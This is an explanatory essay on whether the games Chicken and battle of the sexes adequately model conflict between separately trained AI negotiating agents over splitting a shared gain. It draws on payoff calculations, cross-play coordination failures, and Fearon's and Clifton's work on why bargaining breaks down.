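# Whether Chicken and battle of the sexes model conflict between AI systems over dividing gains

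## Two games about who gets the larger share

Chicken and battle of the sexes are standard games in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each game has two players with two options apiece, and both players do badly if neither gives way. Political scientists have long used such games to think about disputes between states, and AI safety researchers now use them to think about disputes between AI systems.

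*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) starts from a situation in which two firms deploy negotiating systems without first coordinating on how those systems will behave. Suppose a sensor maker and a drone maker could build a product together that would bring in $10 million, which neither could earn alone. Each company has trained an AI agent to negotiate for it. The two possible contracts split the money $7 million to $3 million, one in favor of the sensor maker and the other in favor of the drone maker. Both companies would rather have either contract than none, but they want different ones, and because they trained their agents separately, they haven't settled beforehand which it will be.

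Agents already haggle over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week, with no human stepping in, and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs of the market, the same owner's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted for the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Presumably both people were better off at either price than with no sale. The $27 in between is what there was to fight over. (Every agent there was a Claude model, though, so the experiment did not pit rival developers' systems against each other.)

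A distributional conflict is a disagreement over how to share a gain that every party prefers to no agreement. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner used the term for disputes between states over matters such as the radio spectrum. The states agreed on which outcomes to avoid but not on which of the good outcomes to choose.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, probably the best-known game, models a different problem, in which the players agree on the good outcome but each has an incentive to cheat. In the version in Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, two players who both cooperate lose 1 each, two who both defect lose 2 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the other player loses 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does (0 rather than −1, or −2 rather than −3). So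 both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Most real negotiations involve both problems, one after the other. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states making a treaty must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then stop each other from reneging. The two companies are in the same position. A threat to retaliate might keep the drone maker from breaking a contract it has signed, but it doesn't settle which contract to sign.

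*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash, that could be made better for someone without making it worse for anyone else. Disagreement alone does not count, so if the two agents haggle bitterly and then sign the 7 to 3 contract, they have had a distributional conflict but not a conflict in this sense.

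### The two payoff tables

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers race at each other and the first to swerve loses. In the contract case, each agent either insists on 7 or yields. If both yield, they split the 10 evenly. If both insist, the talks fail and neither company gets anything. The sensor maker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Chicken | Drone maker yields | Drone maker insists |
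|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker yields | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Sensor maker insists | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Battle of the sexes, which many writers now call Bach or Stravinsky, started as a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. In a version with the two companies, each agent signs one of two drafts without seeing which one the other signs, and the contract takes effect only if the drafts match.

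| Battle of the sexes | Drone maker signs the draft giving it 3 | Drone maker signs the draft giving it 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker signs the draft giving it 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Sensor maker signs the draft giving it 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 7 |

Chicken and battle of the sexes have the same payoffs in three of their four outcomes, if signing one's own favourite draft counts as insisting and signing the other side's favourite counts as yielding. They differ only when both agents yield. In that case, the two companies get 5 each in Chicken but nothing in battle of the sexes, where each agent has signed the draft that the other gave up.

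A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both games have two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the first, the sensor maker gets 7 and the drone maker gets 3, and in the second the shares are reversed. In the first equilibrium, the drone maker's agent would drop from 3 to 0 if it insisted, and the sensor maker's agent would get less than 7 if it gave way. Both outcomes are also efficient, meaning no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The even split in Chicken is efficient too, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its share from 5 to 7 by insisting.

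Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently, and both tables meet the definition. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because when played once it has a single equilibrium, which is bad for everyone. However, a small change turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the 3 is replaced with −1, yielding to an insistent opponent is worse than having the talks collapse, so insisting is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

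### Randomising, and tossing a shared coin

Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives each option a probability. Each game has one further equilibrium, in which both players use mixed strategies. It is the only equilibrium that treats the two players alike, so it is a natural guess when nothing identifies which agent should get 7.

To find it in Chicken, write p for the probability that the drone maker's agent insists. The sensor maker's agent gets 7 from insisting if the other yields and 0 if it does not, so insisting is worth 7(1 − p) on average. Yielding is worth 5 if the other yields and 3 if it insists, or 5(1 − p) + 3p, which comes to 5 − 2p. If one of these were larger, the agent would do better to choose that option every time. It has reason to randomise only when they are equal:

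7 − 7p = 5 − 2p, so 5p = 2 and p = 0.4.

The game is symmetric, so each agent insists with probability 0.4. Both insist 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, and each agent's expected payoff is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2.

In battle of the sexes, let q be the probability that the drone maker's agent insists on its own draft. Insisting is worth 7(1 − q) to the sensor maker's agent, as before. But yielding now pays only when the other agent insists, so it is worth 3q. Setting the two equal gives

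7 − 7q = 3q, so 10q = 7 and q = 0.7.

The drafts fail to match when both agents insist (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time) or both yield (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), for a total of 58%. Each agent's expected payoff is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, less than the 3 it would get from the worse of the two contracts.

These failure rates vary greatly with the payoffs. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a player who stands firm against a yielding opponent gains 1, the one who yields loses 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. By the same calculation, each player stands firm one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) sets the loss from a crash at 100, which lowers the crash rate to one in ten thousand. The 16% above therefore depends heavily on the assumption that failed talks leave each company with 0, only 3 below the smaller share.

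A shared coin toss would avoid the failures altogether. Suppose both agents see the same toss, and heads means the first contract and tails the second. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. An agent that insists when it should yield gets 0 instead of 3, and one that yields when it should insist gets 5 instead of 7 in Chicken, or 0 instead of 7 in battle of the sexes. If both follow the coin, each has an expected payoff of 5 in either game. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players act on a common random signal and none of them can gain by departing from it alone. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses Chicken as the standard illustration, with two cars that approach a crossing and must each stop or go, and a traffic light as the common signal. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

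Stastny and colleagues consider tossing a fair coin the most reasonable way to play battle of the sexes when the two sides are in equal positions. But both agents must see the same toss and agree on what heads means, and somebody has to arrange that in advance.

### How a learning agent plays

A trained agent has a policy, a rule that gives each option a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise a numerical reward, which here would be the agent's share of the 10. Saying that the agent "prefers" 7 to 3 means only that 7 is a higher reward.

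The simplest kind is the naive learner, which improves its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its rule as repeated small steps in whatever direction would raise the learner's expected reward if the other player stayed the same. In the Chicken table, if the other agent insists with probability p, insisting beats yielding by (7 − 7p) − (5 − 2p) = 2 − 5p. A naive learner therefore insists more often when the other agent insists less than 40% of the time, and less often when the other insists more than that. As a result, two naive learners who start near the mixed equilibrium drive each other away from it. If one insists slightly more than 40% of the time, the other learns to yield, which increases the first learner's advantage from insisting. *Learning in two-player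 games between transparent opponents* (2020) gives the same end state, in which one learner always insists and the other always yields, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both learn to defect.

But those two learners adapted to each other, unlike the two companies' agents. Developers often train by self-play, in which an agent practises against itself or against partners that learn alongside it. The companies' agents meet in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a lever game to show how much results can differ between the two. Two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settled on one of the nine and scored the full point in training, then failed entirely with partners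 from other runs, which had settled on different levers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that self-play picks arbitrarily among equally good conventions, and that nothing in the training objective records which one it picked.

Unlike the players in the lever game, the agents in the contract game prefer different agreements. Suppose that each company trains its agent by self-play, and that each training run is equally likely to end in either convention, "7 for the sensor maker" or "7 for the drone maker". Both agents do well in training, but when they meet, their conventions agree only half the time. A quarter of the time both insist, and a quarter of the time both yield. In battle of the sexes, this means no deal in half of all meetings and an average of 2.5 each. In Chicken, talks collapse in only a quarter of meetings and the average is 3.75 each, because the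 meetings where both yield end in an even split. In both games, each agent is doing what worked in training, without randomising or being reckless.

Stastny and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs generally still cooperated. In a repeated battle of the sexes with unequal payoffs, agents did somewhat worse with partners from other runs than with those they had trained with, and much worse if the two had been trained toward different ideas of a good joint outcome, such as the largest total or the more equal split. These were small agents in simple games, so the result is better evidence about the structure of the problem than about how often today's language models would fail.

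### What a good model would have to do

Chicken and battle of the sexes each represent a conflict as a table of four cells. Whether that is a good enough model of distributional conflict between AI systems depends on the model's purpose. It should at least predict when bargaining fails, who gains when it succeeds, and what would prevent the failures.

Language-model agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), but 330 of 1,080 trials in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) ended without agreement. A model of bargaining ought to give some reason for the difference. The supply-chain agents also divided the surplus quite differently depending on which company had supplied the language model. The payoff tables for Chicken and battle of the sexes can't predict which side will get more,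 because both are symmetric, so for every equilibrium that gives the sensor maker 7 there is another that gives it 3.

The most useful recent evidence on prevention comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Some of its tests gave each member of a group a separate agent and had the agents arrange a shared food order, or a lodging booking in which everyone's payments had to add up to the price. In each case one person had made a particular request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others paid less. A single agent acting for the whole group honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. Across all the paper's settings, the remedies that helped included explicit instructions about procedure, a team leader, and a check that made agents read each other's messages before committing, but the two games' tables include neither a leader nor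 messages.

Other games add some of the features that Chicken and battle of the sexes lack. In the Nash demand game, players can demand any share, and in the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split that the other can only accept or refuse. In the war of attrition, players choose how long to hold out, and waiting lowers their payoffs. Chicken becomes a rather different game if a player can commit by visibly removing its own option to yield.

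## The case that the two games capture the conflict

Fearon takes the standard definition of a bargaining problem from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash and a 1960 book by the economist Thomas Schelling. Like the definition in Stastny and colleagues, it requires only multiple equilibria that the parties rank differently but all prefer to no agreement. The smallest games that can meet this definition have two players with two options each, as Chicken and battle of the sexes do. Fearon calls the two games "minimal models" of a bargaining problem, although he thinks they leave out too much to explain real negotiations.

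The argument for the games is that they include the source of the conflict. Each agent can get its favourite deal only if the other gives way, and if neither does, both lose a deal they wanted. Offers, deadlines and bluffs affect how such a conflict develops, but it can exist without them.

### Two demands on a surplus of 10

Suppose the two companies' agents must each demand either $7 million or $3 million of the $10 million. If one demands $7 million and the other $3 million, each gets what it demanded. If both demand $7 million, the demands exceed the total and neither gets anything. Since either agent could be the one that gets $7 million, these are three possible outcomes, and Chicken and battle of the sexes share all three.

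If both agents name 3, 4 is left over, and which game they are playing depends on what happens to it. If they share the remainder equally, each gets 3 + 2 = 5, and the game is Chicken. If the two proposals must match exactly, as two drafts of a contract must, then demands that total 6 fail, as do demands that total 14, and the game is battle of the sexes.

Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, put these games on a single scale, x, which is what each agent gets when both ask for 3. In the contract case, any x between 3 and 7 gives Chicken, which they call by its biological name, Hawk Dove. An x below 3 gives a coordination game such as battle of the sexes. When x is exactly 3, each agent gets what it asked for and neither gets the remaining 4. This makes the game a small version of the Nash demand game.

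The mixed equilibrium changes smoothly along this scale. If we replace the 5 in the earlier calculation for Chicken with x, each agent insists with probability p = (7 − x)/(10 − x).

| Each gets, if both ask for 3 | Game | Each agent insists | Both insist | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chicken | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 3 | Small Nash demand game | 57% | 33% | 3 |
| 0 | Battle of the sexes | 70% | 49% | 2.1 |

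The right value of x depends on what the parties are dividing. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, use the sale of a house as their example. The buyer and the seller can each insist on a favourable price or accept a less favourable one to close the deal, and if both give way, they meet in the middle. Money is easy to divide, so Chicken suits a dispute over price. Two incompatible technical standards have no midpoint, and if each side adopts the other's, their equipment still won't connect, so battle of the sexes suits that case better.

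It might seem that the result depends on forbidding every other demand. It does to some extent, but the two-demand game doesn't vanish when the agents can ask for whatever they like. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that if two players can claim any share of a pie, one equilibrium still has both of them randomising between 30% and 70%. This is easy to check for the version in which leftovers go to waste. Suppose the drone maker's agent asks for 7 four times in seven and for 3 otherwise. If the sensor maker's agent asks for 5, it gets a deal only when the other asks for 3. It would have got a deal in exactly the same cases by asking for 7, so it has no reason to ask for 5. (The open game also has a great many other equilibria, including an even split.)

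### How open demands can shrink to two

The contract example fixes the numbers 7 and 3 in advance. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) let the players choose how much to demand and still end up with a two-by-two table.

In the model, two sides each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can leave the division alone or challenge it by claiming a larger share, and a challenge irrevocably commits it to fight unless the other concedes. If neither side challenges, nothing changes, and if both do, they fight. If only one does, the other sees the claim and decides whether to concede or fight. The winner of a fight takes all the territory, and fighting harms both sides.

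Suppose the territory is worth 10 and each side holds 5. A fight is a coin toss that costs each side 2, so each can expect 5 − 2 = 3 from fighting. A side will therefore accept any claim that leaves it at least 3, so the largest claim it will accept is 7. A challenger has no reason to claim 6 when it could have 7. If it claims 8, the other side fights, and the challenger can expect only 3. The challenger's only sensible options are therefore to claim 7 or to make no claim.

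If making a challenge reduces the challenger's payoff by 1, a lone challenger ends up with 6 and its opponent with 3. Each side gets 5 if neither challenges and 2 if both do. This is Chicken, because a side does better by challenging if the other doesn't (6 rather than 5) but worse if the other does (2 rather than 3).

Chicken alone does not determine who backs down. Baliga and Sjöström resolve this by assuming that each side knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's. The cost can be negative if, for example, looking tough wins support at home. When the possible costs are spread widely enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which each side challenges if its cost is below a cutoff. In the example, if costs are spread evenly between −1 and 3, the cutoff is 1, so each side challenges half the time and they fight a quarter of the time.

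In the model, making fights more damaging can also make them more common. If each side loses 3 in a fight instead of 2, a challenged side expects only 2 from fighting and will concede up to 8. Challenging becomes more tempting, and the chance of a fight rises from a quarter to about a third. Baliga and Sjöström find that this reverses once fights are so damaging that a challenged side would give up everything, because the challenger then can't extract any more.

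The table can also be a stag hunt instead of Chicken. In a stag hunt, a game of mutual fear, a side challenges only because it expects the other to. Three conditions together produce it: fighting must cause fairly small losses, striking first must bring a large advantage, and each side must care more about keeping what it has than about gaining the same amount.

Suppose each side values a unit of its own territory at 2 and a unit of the other's at 1. Each side loses 0.5 in value by fighting, and a lone challenger would win a fight 80% of the time. A challenged side would then give up as much as 3.75 units to avoid fighting, losing 7.5 in value. If it had also challenged, the fight would have been even, and its expected loss would have been only 3. A side therefore gains 4.5 by challenging if the other side also challenges, but only 3.75 if the other stays quiet. If making a challenge uses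 up 4 in value, each side stays quiet as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

When fights are very damaging, or striking first brings no advantage, the contest is again like Chicken. Baliga and Sjöström say Chicken also results if each further unit of territory is worth more than the last, as it may be when national prestige depends on holding all of it.

This helps in modeling AI systems because it gives conditions under which Chicken is the wrong model. A developer who assumed Chicken might make an agent tougher to deter the other side. In a game of mutual fear, the same change could provoke the challenge it was meant to prevent.

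Still, the reduction needs some strong assumptions. It assumes that each side knows exactly how much the other would concede. If the sensor maker's agent had to guess whether the drone maker would settle for 3 or hold out for 4, it might reasonably consider several demands, and the table would need more rows. The model also assumes an existing division that stays in place if nobody challenges it. Two companies launching their first joint product have no such division, unlike companies renewing a contract.

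### Who gets the larger share

Political scientists have used battle of the sexes to argue that cooperation is often a struggle over terms. According to Fearon, Krasner thought that problems like battle of the sexes were more common in international relations than problems of cheating like the Prisoner's Dilemma. (Krasner put Chicken in the same group as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Fearon points out is not how most game theorists see it.)

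Krasner's evidence came from agreements on global communications. Before the 1970s, states had little trouble allocating the radio spectrum because they mainly needed to agree on some allocation and cared little which one. New technology later gave some of them different interests and more power, and they began to fight over who got what. Krasner concluded that relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, the stronger states acted as they wished and no common rules emerged.

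Krasner complained that other scholars treated cooperation as a puzzle to be solved by clever institutions. Such institutions may be enough where everyone can gain. But when the parties must choose between splits of 7 to 3 and 3 to 7, no institution can give both of them the 7.

The symmetric table does not show how power would affect the outcome, so the political scientist Jack Knight changed what the players get when they fail to agree. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, explains the argument using relations between men and women. In many societies women had more to lose from a serious disagreement, because they had worse alternatives or faced violence. Both sides knew this, so they tended to settle on the outcome that men preferred. Over many encounters, people came to expect that outcome, and the expectation became an informal rule. Knight (1992),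 in *Institutions and Social Conflict*, treats institutions mainly as products of conflict over who benefits, since people who expect a rule to affect their share will fight over the rule.

A small change to the contract example produces the same effect. Suppose a failed deal costs the drone maker 2, perhaps because it has already hired staff for the project, while the sensor maker still gets 0. In battle of the sexes, the sensor maker's agent does better by insisting as long as the other agent insists less than 70% of the time. For the drone maker's agent, that threshold falls to 9/14, or about 64%. If both agents are naive learners that start out insisting two times in three, the sensor maker's agent learns to insist more, because its opponent insists less than 70% of the time, while the drone maker's agent learns to yield, because its opponent insists more than 64% of the time. They end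 up with a 7 to 3 split in the sensor maker's favour.

Knight's version therefore partly predicts who gains. The table shows how an existing advantage can become a lasting convention, but it takes that advantage as given and doesn't explain where it came from.

Group size, as well as payoffs, can give one side an advantage. Amadae and Watts simulated 200 agents in two groups that played Chicken repeatedly and remembered how members of the other group had behaved. Every agent faced the same payoffs, yet the larger group tended to come out ahead when conflict caused large losses, and the smaller group when the losses were small. Earlier work with the Nash demand game had usually found that the majority gained. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often, so they adapt faster, and the slower group in effect holds firm in bargaining.

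### Why AI researchers use the games

AI researchers also choose such small games for practical reasons, partly because training agents on them takes little compute. In a single round of Chicken, an agent's whole policy is one number, its probability of insisting. If two agents play repeatedly and remember only the previous round, each needs five numbers, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. A researcher can train hundreds of pairs, change one feature of the learning rule and train them all again.

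Another reason is that the equilibria are known, so a researcher can compare where the agents end up with what theory predicts. In the standard models of learning, two populations playing Chicken almost always end with one side insisting and the other yielding, for example with all buyers bargaining hard and all sellers giving in. Arigapudi and colleagues cite two experiments in which human players, who could see exactly what each option would pay, settled into that pattern. But they also prove that if many newcomers learn from only a few past encounters, both populations can settle into a stable mixture of insisting and yielding, in which negotiations often fail. Anyone who trains agents on Chicken can vary how much the agents observe and see which pattern appears.

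Failure is also easy to measure, because every efficient outcome in the two tables adds up to 10. When separately trained agents average 3.75 each in Chicken, they collect 7.5 of the 10 available and lose a quarter of the surplus. Researchers can rarely calculate this loss in real trades, because they would need to know the lowest price the seller would have accepted and the highest the buyer would have paid.

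Small games also help theorists who design remedies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies players who submit computer programs to act for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the programs so that every player is at least as well off as before, whatever the original programs were. One way to build it is to have the programs check whether they are about to reach an inefficient outcome and, if so, replace it with one that is better for every player. In the contract case, two agents that were both about to insist would move from 0 each to some split of the 10. The designer of such a remedy must be able to say which outcomes count as failures, and these are easy to see in a four-cell table. A similarly small game, the Demand Game, was the central example in earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues on players who delegate their choices to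 representatives, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) analyses it again.

These conveniences make the games a sensible first test, though they are not evidence that real negotiations resemble the payoff tables. If a training method can't get two agents to agree on one of two contracts when both know exactly what each contract is worth, there is little reason to trust it with a harder negotiation.

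### What the case concedes

Defenders of the two games have to leave out the option of firmly demanding an even split. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a bargaining game over a resource of 10 in which players can ask for 3, 5 or 7. If players don't randomise, the game has three equilibria, in which they ask for 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. Models of how behaviour evolves in this game have tended to favour the even split over the other two.

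In Chicken, either agent can do better than the even split by switching to 7. If both agents could ask for 5 and did, switching to 7 would prevent a deal, because 7 and 5 add up to more than 10. The even split therefore looks unstable in Chicken partly because the game leaves out the option to ask for 5. Battle of the sexes has no even split unless the agents share a coin toss.

The tables also assume that both agents know the payoffs. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (2009) grants that simple matrix games can capture distributional conflict, but objects that they usually do so by leaving out uncertainty and the need to learn. Both agents in the tables know that the drone maker would rather accept 3 than lose the deal, but in a real negotiation the sensor maker's agent may have only the drone maker's word that 3 is too little.

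## The case that bargaining does not fit a two-by-two game

Fearon called Chicken and battle of the sexes minimal models mostly as a criticism. Both games have the conflicting rankings that make a bargaining problem, but he thinks no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. Real bargaining takes time, as the parties trade offers or hold out for a concession. Each side is also usually unsure of the least the other would accept, which makes bluffing worthwhile. In the two payoff tables, each agent acts once, at the same time as the other, and knows all the other's payoffs.

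Fearon thinks two-by-two games confused his own field, international relations. Chicken and battle of the sexes look so little like haggling that scholars mostly didn't see them as models of bargaining. Many instead used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is better suited to studying how parties enforce a deal they have already made. Wagner (1983) had already argued, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt were usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars used them to explain.

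### Choosing the matrix

Political scientists in the 1980s tried to explain why states cooperate on some issues more than others by asking which two-by-two game each issue resembled. Arthur Stein saw arms-limitation talks and the International Coffee Agreement as Prisoner's Dilemmas, and product standards and air traffic rules as coordination problems. Fearon objects that the theory did not specify how the states ranked the four outcomes, or what "cooperate" and "defect" meant in a particular case. The analyst had to decide both beforehand, and the explanation depended mostly on those decisions.

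Suppose three analysts study the two companies. The first thinks that agents who both give way will meet in the middle, so she enters 5 for that outcome and gets Chicken, where talks fail 16% of the time if both agents randomise. The second thinks that mismatched drafts are worthless, so he enters 0 and gets battle of the sexes, where the figure is 58%. The third thinks that each company would rather walk away than accept 3, and gets a Prisoner's Dilemma, where talks always fail. The analysts use the same game theory but disagree about the companies, and they can't use the theory to work out who is right.

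Fearon suspects that the payoffs are so hard to assign because the games are bad models of what leaders face. This argument is less convincing, because richer models also need assumptions about preferences, usually more of them. A model with offers over time, for instance, needs an assumption about how impatient each side is. Baliga and Sjöström partly answer the complaint by deriving the two-by-two table in their model of disputed territory from the losses fighting would cause.

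### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Asking which two-by-two game a case resembles also suggests that it can resemble only one. Fearon thinks Krasner was wrong to ask whether coordination problems were more common than problems of cheating, since most treaties involve both, one after the other.

Modeling bargaining and enforcement in separate tables would still leave out how the two affect each other. The drone maker has little reason to bargain seriously over the terms if it expects the sensor maker to break any contract. If it expects the contract to last for decades, it has more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers, as Fearon shows with a formal model.

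This also makes the historical evidence hard to interpret. Putnam and Bayne found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit, and other studies of negotiations report similar findings. Fearon takes this as support for his view that bargaining is often the bigger obstacle. But he points out that governments rarely negotiate seriously over deals they expect to be unenforceable, so studies of actual negotiations will tend to understate the enforcement problem. Experiments with AI agents can have the same bias, because if the software carries out every deal automatically, any failures must come from the bargaining.

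### Knowing the payoffs

In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), James Sebenius objects that the tables leave out uncertainty and learning. The article draws partly on his experience working on Wall Street mergers and serving on the US delegation to the Law of the Sea talks.

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the rules and payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on. When they allow for private information, they usually still assume that both sides start from the same odds about what the other might want. Sebenius wrote that few of the negotiations he had seen came close to meeting this requirement. His objection therefore also applies to many of the richer games, although he didn't think it invalidated game theory.

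He also complained that treating cooperation as all-or-nothing hides the gains that negotiators fail to find. Suppose the drone maker thinks the product has a 70% chance of meeting its sales target, and the sensor maker thinks it has only a 30% chance. They could add a clause under which the sensor maker pays the drone maker 1 if sales meet the target and receives 1 if they don't. Based on its own forecast, each company would expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both tables fix the total at 10, so neither can represent the gains from such a clause. To find it, the companies have to learn about each other's forecasts, and each may worry that revealing its own will weaken its position on the main split.

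Sebenius reports that in bargaining exercises, experienced negotiators reached agreements spread widely across the range that both sides would accept. A model with two possible contracts would leave out most of those outcomes, though it might still help predict when talks fail.

### Three explanations for a costly fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because fighting brings losses to both sides, there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. Any explanation of war between rational states must therefore account for their failure to reach one. In his example, two parties dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. If 10 is at stake and each side loses 2 by fighting, the range for each side's share runs from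 3 to 7. The two contracts in the payoff tables are the ends of this range. Of the splits between them, Chicken includes only the even one, and battle of the sexes includes none.

Fearon finds three possible explanations: the parties have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, they cannot make binding promises, or the stakes cannot be divided. He considers the last less convincing than the others.

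Suppose the sensor maker's agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the drone maker would accept 3 and a 10% chance that it needs at least 4. Asking for 6 is safe. Asking for 7 is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 on average, so the agent asks for 7, and one time in ten the talks fail even though neither agent has made a mistake. Announcing that it needs 4 doesn't help the drone maker's agent, because it would say the same if it were willing to accept 3.

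Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Revealing the truth can also hurt the side that reveals it. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew its army's strength better than Russia did, but explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

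Neither payoff table can represent this explanation, that talks fail because an agent doesn't know what the other would accept. In both games, talks fail only because an agent doesn't know what the other will do. A shared coin toss is enough to prevent those failures, but if the drone maker really needs 4, half of all tosses would still give it only 3.

The second explanation concerns promises that a party would later have reason to break. This differs from commitment in Chicken, where a player visibly removes its own option to yield. Suppose two rivals share 10 a year for two years. Either can start a fight, in which each side loses 2 and the winner takes everything from then on. The side that is weaker now would win 20% of the time this year but 90% of the time next year. If the stronger side fights now, it can expect 80% of 20, minus 2, or 14. If it waits, it can get at most 10 this year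 and nothing next year, because fighting would then leave it worse off than getting nothing, so its rival could demand everything.

So the stronger side attacks now, even though both sides would do better if the stronger side received 10 this year and 5 next year. The rising side would promise the 5, but would later have no reason to give it.

Neither Chicken nor battle of the sexes has a problem like this. Once the drone maker's agent expects the other to insist, accepting 3 is its best choice, so the 7 to 3 contract needs no promise to support it. The even split in Chicken is a partial exception, because both agents could promise it and each would then gain by insisting. But Chicken has two other efficient deals, so this exception can't explain why the talks produce no deal. The Prisoner's Dilemma comes closer, and Fearon uses its logic for cases in which attacking first brings such a large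 advantage that no peaceful division is safe.

The third explanation, indivisible stakes, fits the tables best, since each has only two contracts with unequal shares. Fearon doubts that many disputes involve indivisible stakes. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When states do treat an issue as indivisible, he thinks the cause is usually something other than the issue itself, often domestic politics.

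A lottery works in the payoff tables because the loser still gets 3, whereas refusing would give it 0. If the prize were a holy site worth 10 and the loser got nothing, the loser could expect 3 from fighting under the odds and costs above, so it would have no reason to accept the result. For the lottery to work, it would need some way to commit beforehand to accepting a loss. Robert Powell's proposal to settle such disputes by simulating the war has the same weakness.

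### The causes of conflict between AI systems

Clifton brought this argument into AI research with a 2020 agenda on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton presents Chicken as one of three standard models of failed cooperation, but cautions that such simple games do not adequately model many interactions. States facing war, for example, have private information, negotiate over long periods and monitor each other. Clifton recommends the literature on bargaining and war for more complex models, but adds that AI systems may not behave like rational agents at all. An AI trained by evolutionary methods might follow a messy collection of rules of thumb, in which case a more complex game between rational players would also describe it wrongly.

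Two years later, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adapted Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The new list keeps private information and the inability to commit, both of which need a richer model than Chicken or battle of the sexes. It adds miscoordination, which Fearon left out because he assumed the parties would settle on an efficient equilibrium if one existed.

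Clifton uses Chicken to illustrate miscoordination, in which both players drive on because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. In the contract version, this happens if each agent believes the other insists less than 40% of the time. Agents from separate training runs could easily hold such beliefs, or act as if they did, after meeting only partners that yielded.

Fearon discussed a version of the stag hunt, in which both sides want the same equilibrium. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach an efficient outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could communicate. In Chicken, the two sides want different equilibria, so even agents that can talk freely may keep arguing over which to choose.

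Miscoordination may also become relatively more important as AI systems improve. Clifton suggests that advanced systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, which would reveal private information, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Both would reduce the problems that Chicken leaves out. But agents would still sometimes have to commit before knowing what others had committed to, and might make incompatible demands. If so, Chicken could be a better model of very capable AI systems than of the governments that Fearon studied.

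That argument depends on inspection working. Clifton notes that early systems may be able to start a conflict before they can make themselves transparent, and that disclosure might be too slow or too hard to compute. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely in a conflict between AI and people, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. Private information is therefore hard to ignore for the agents that companies use now. For example, the sensor maker can't inspect the drone maker's agent to find out whether it would accept 3.

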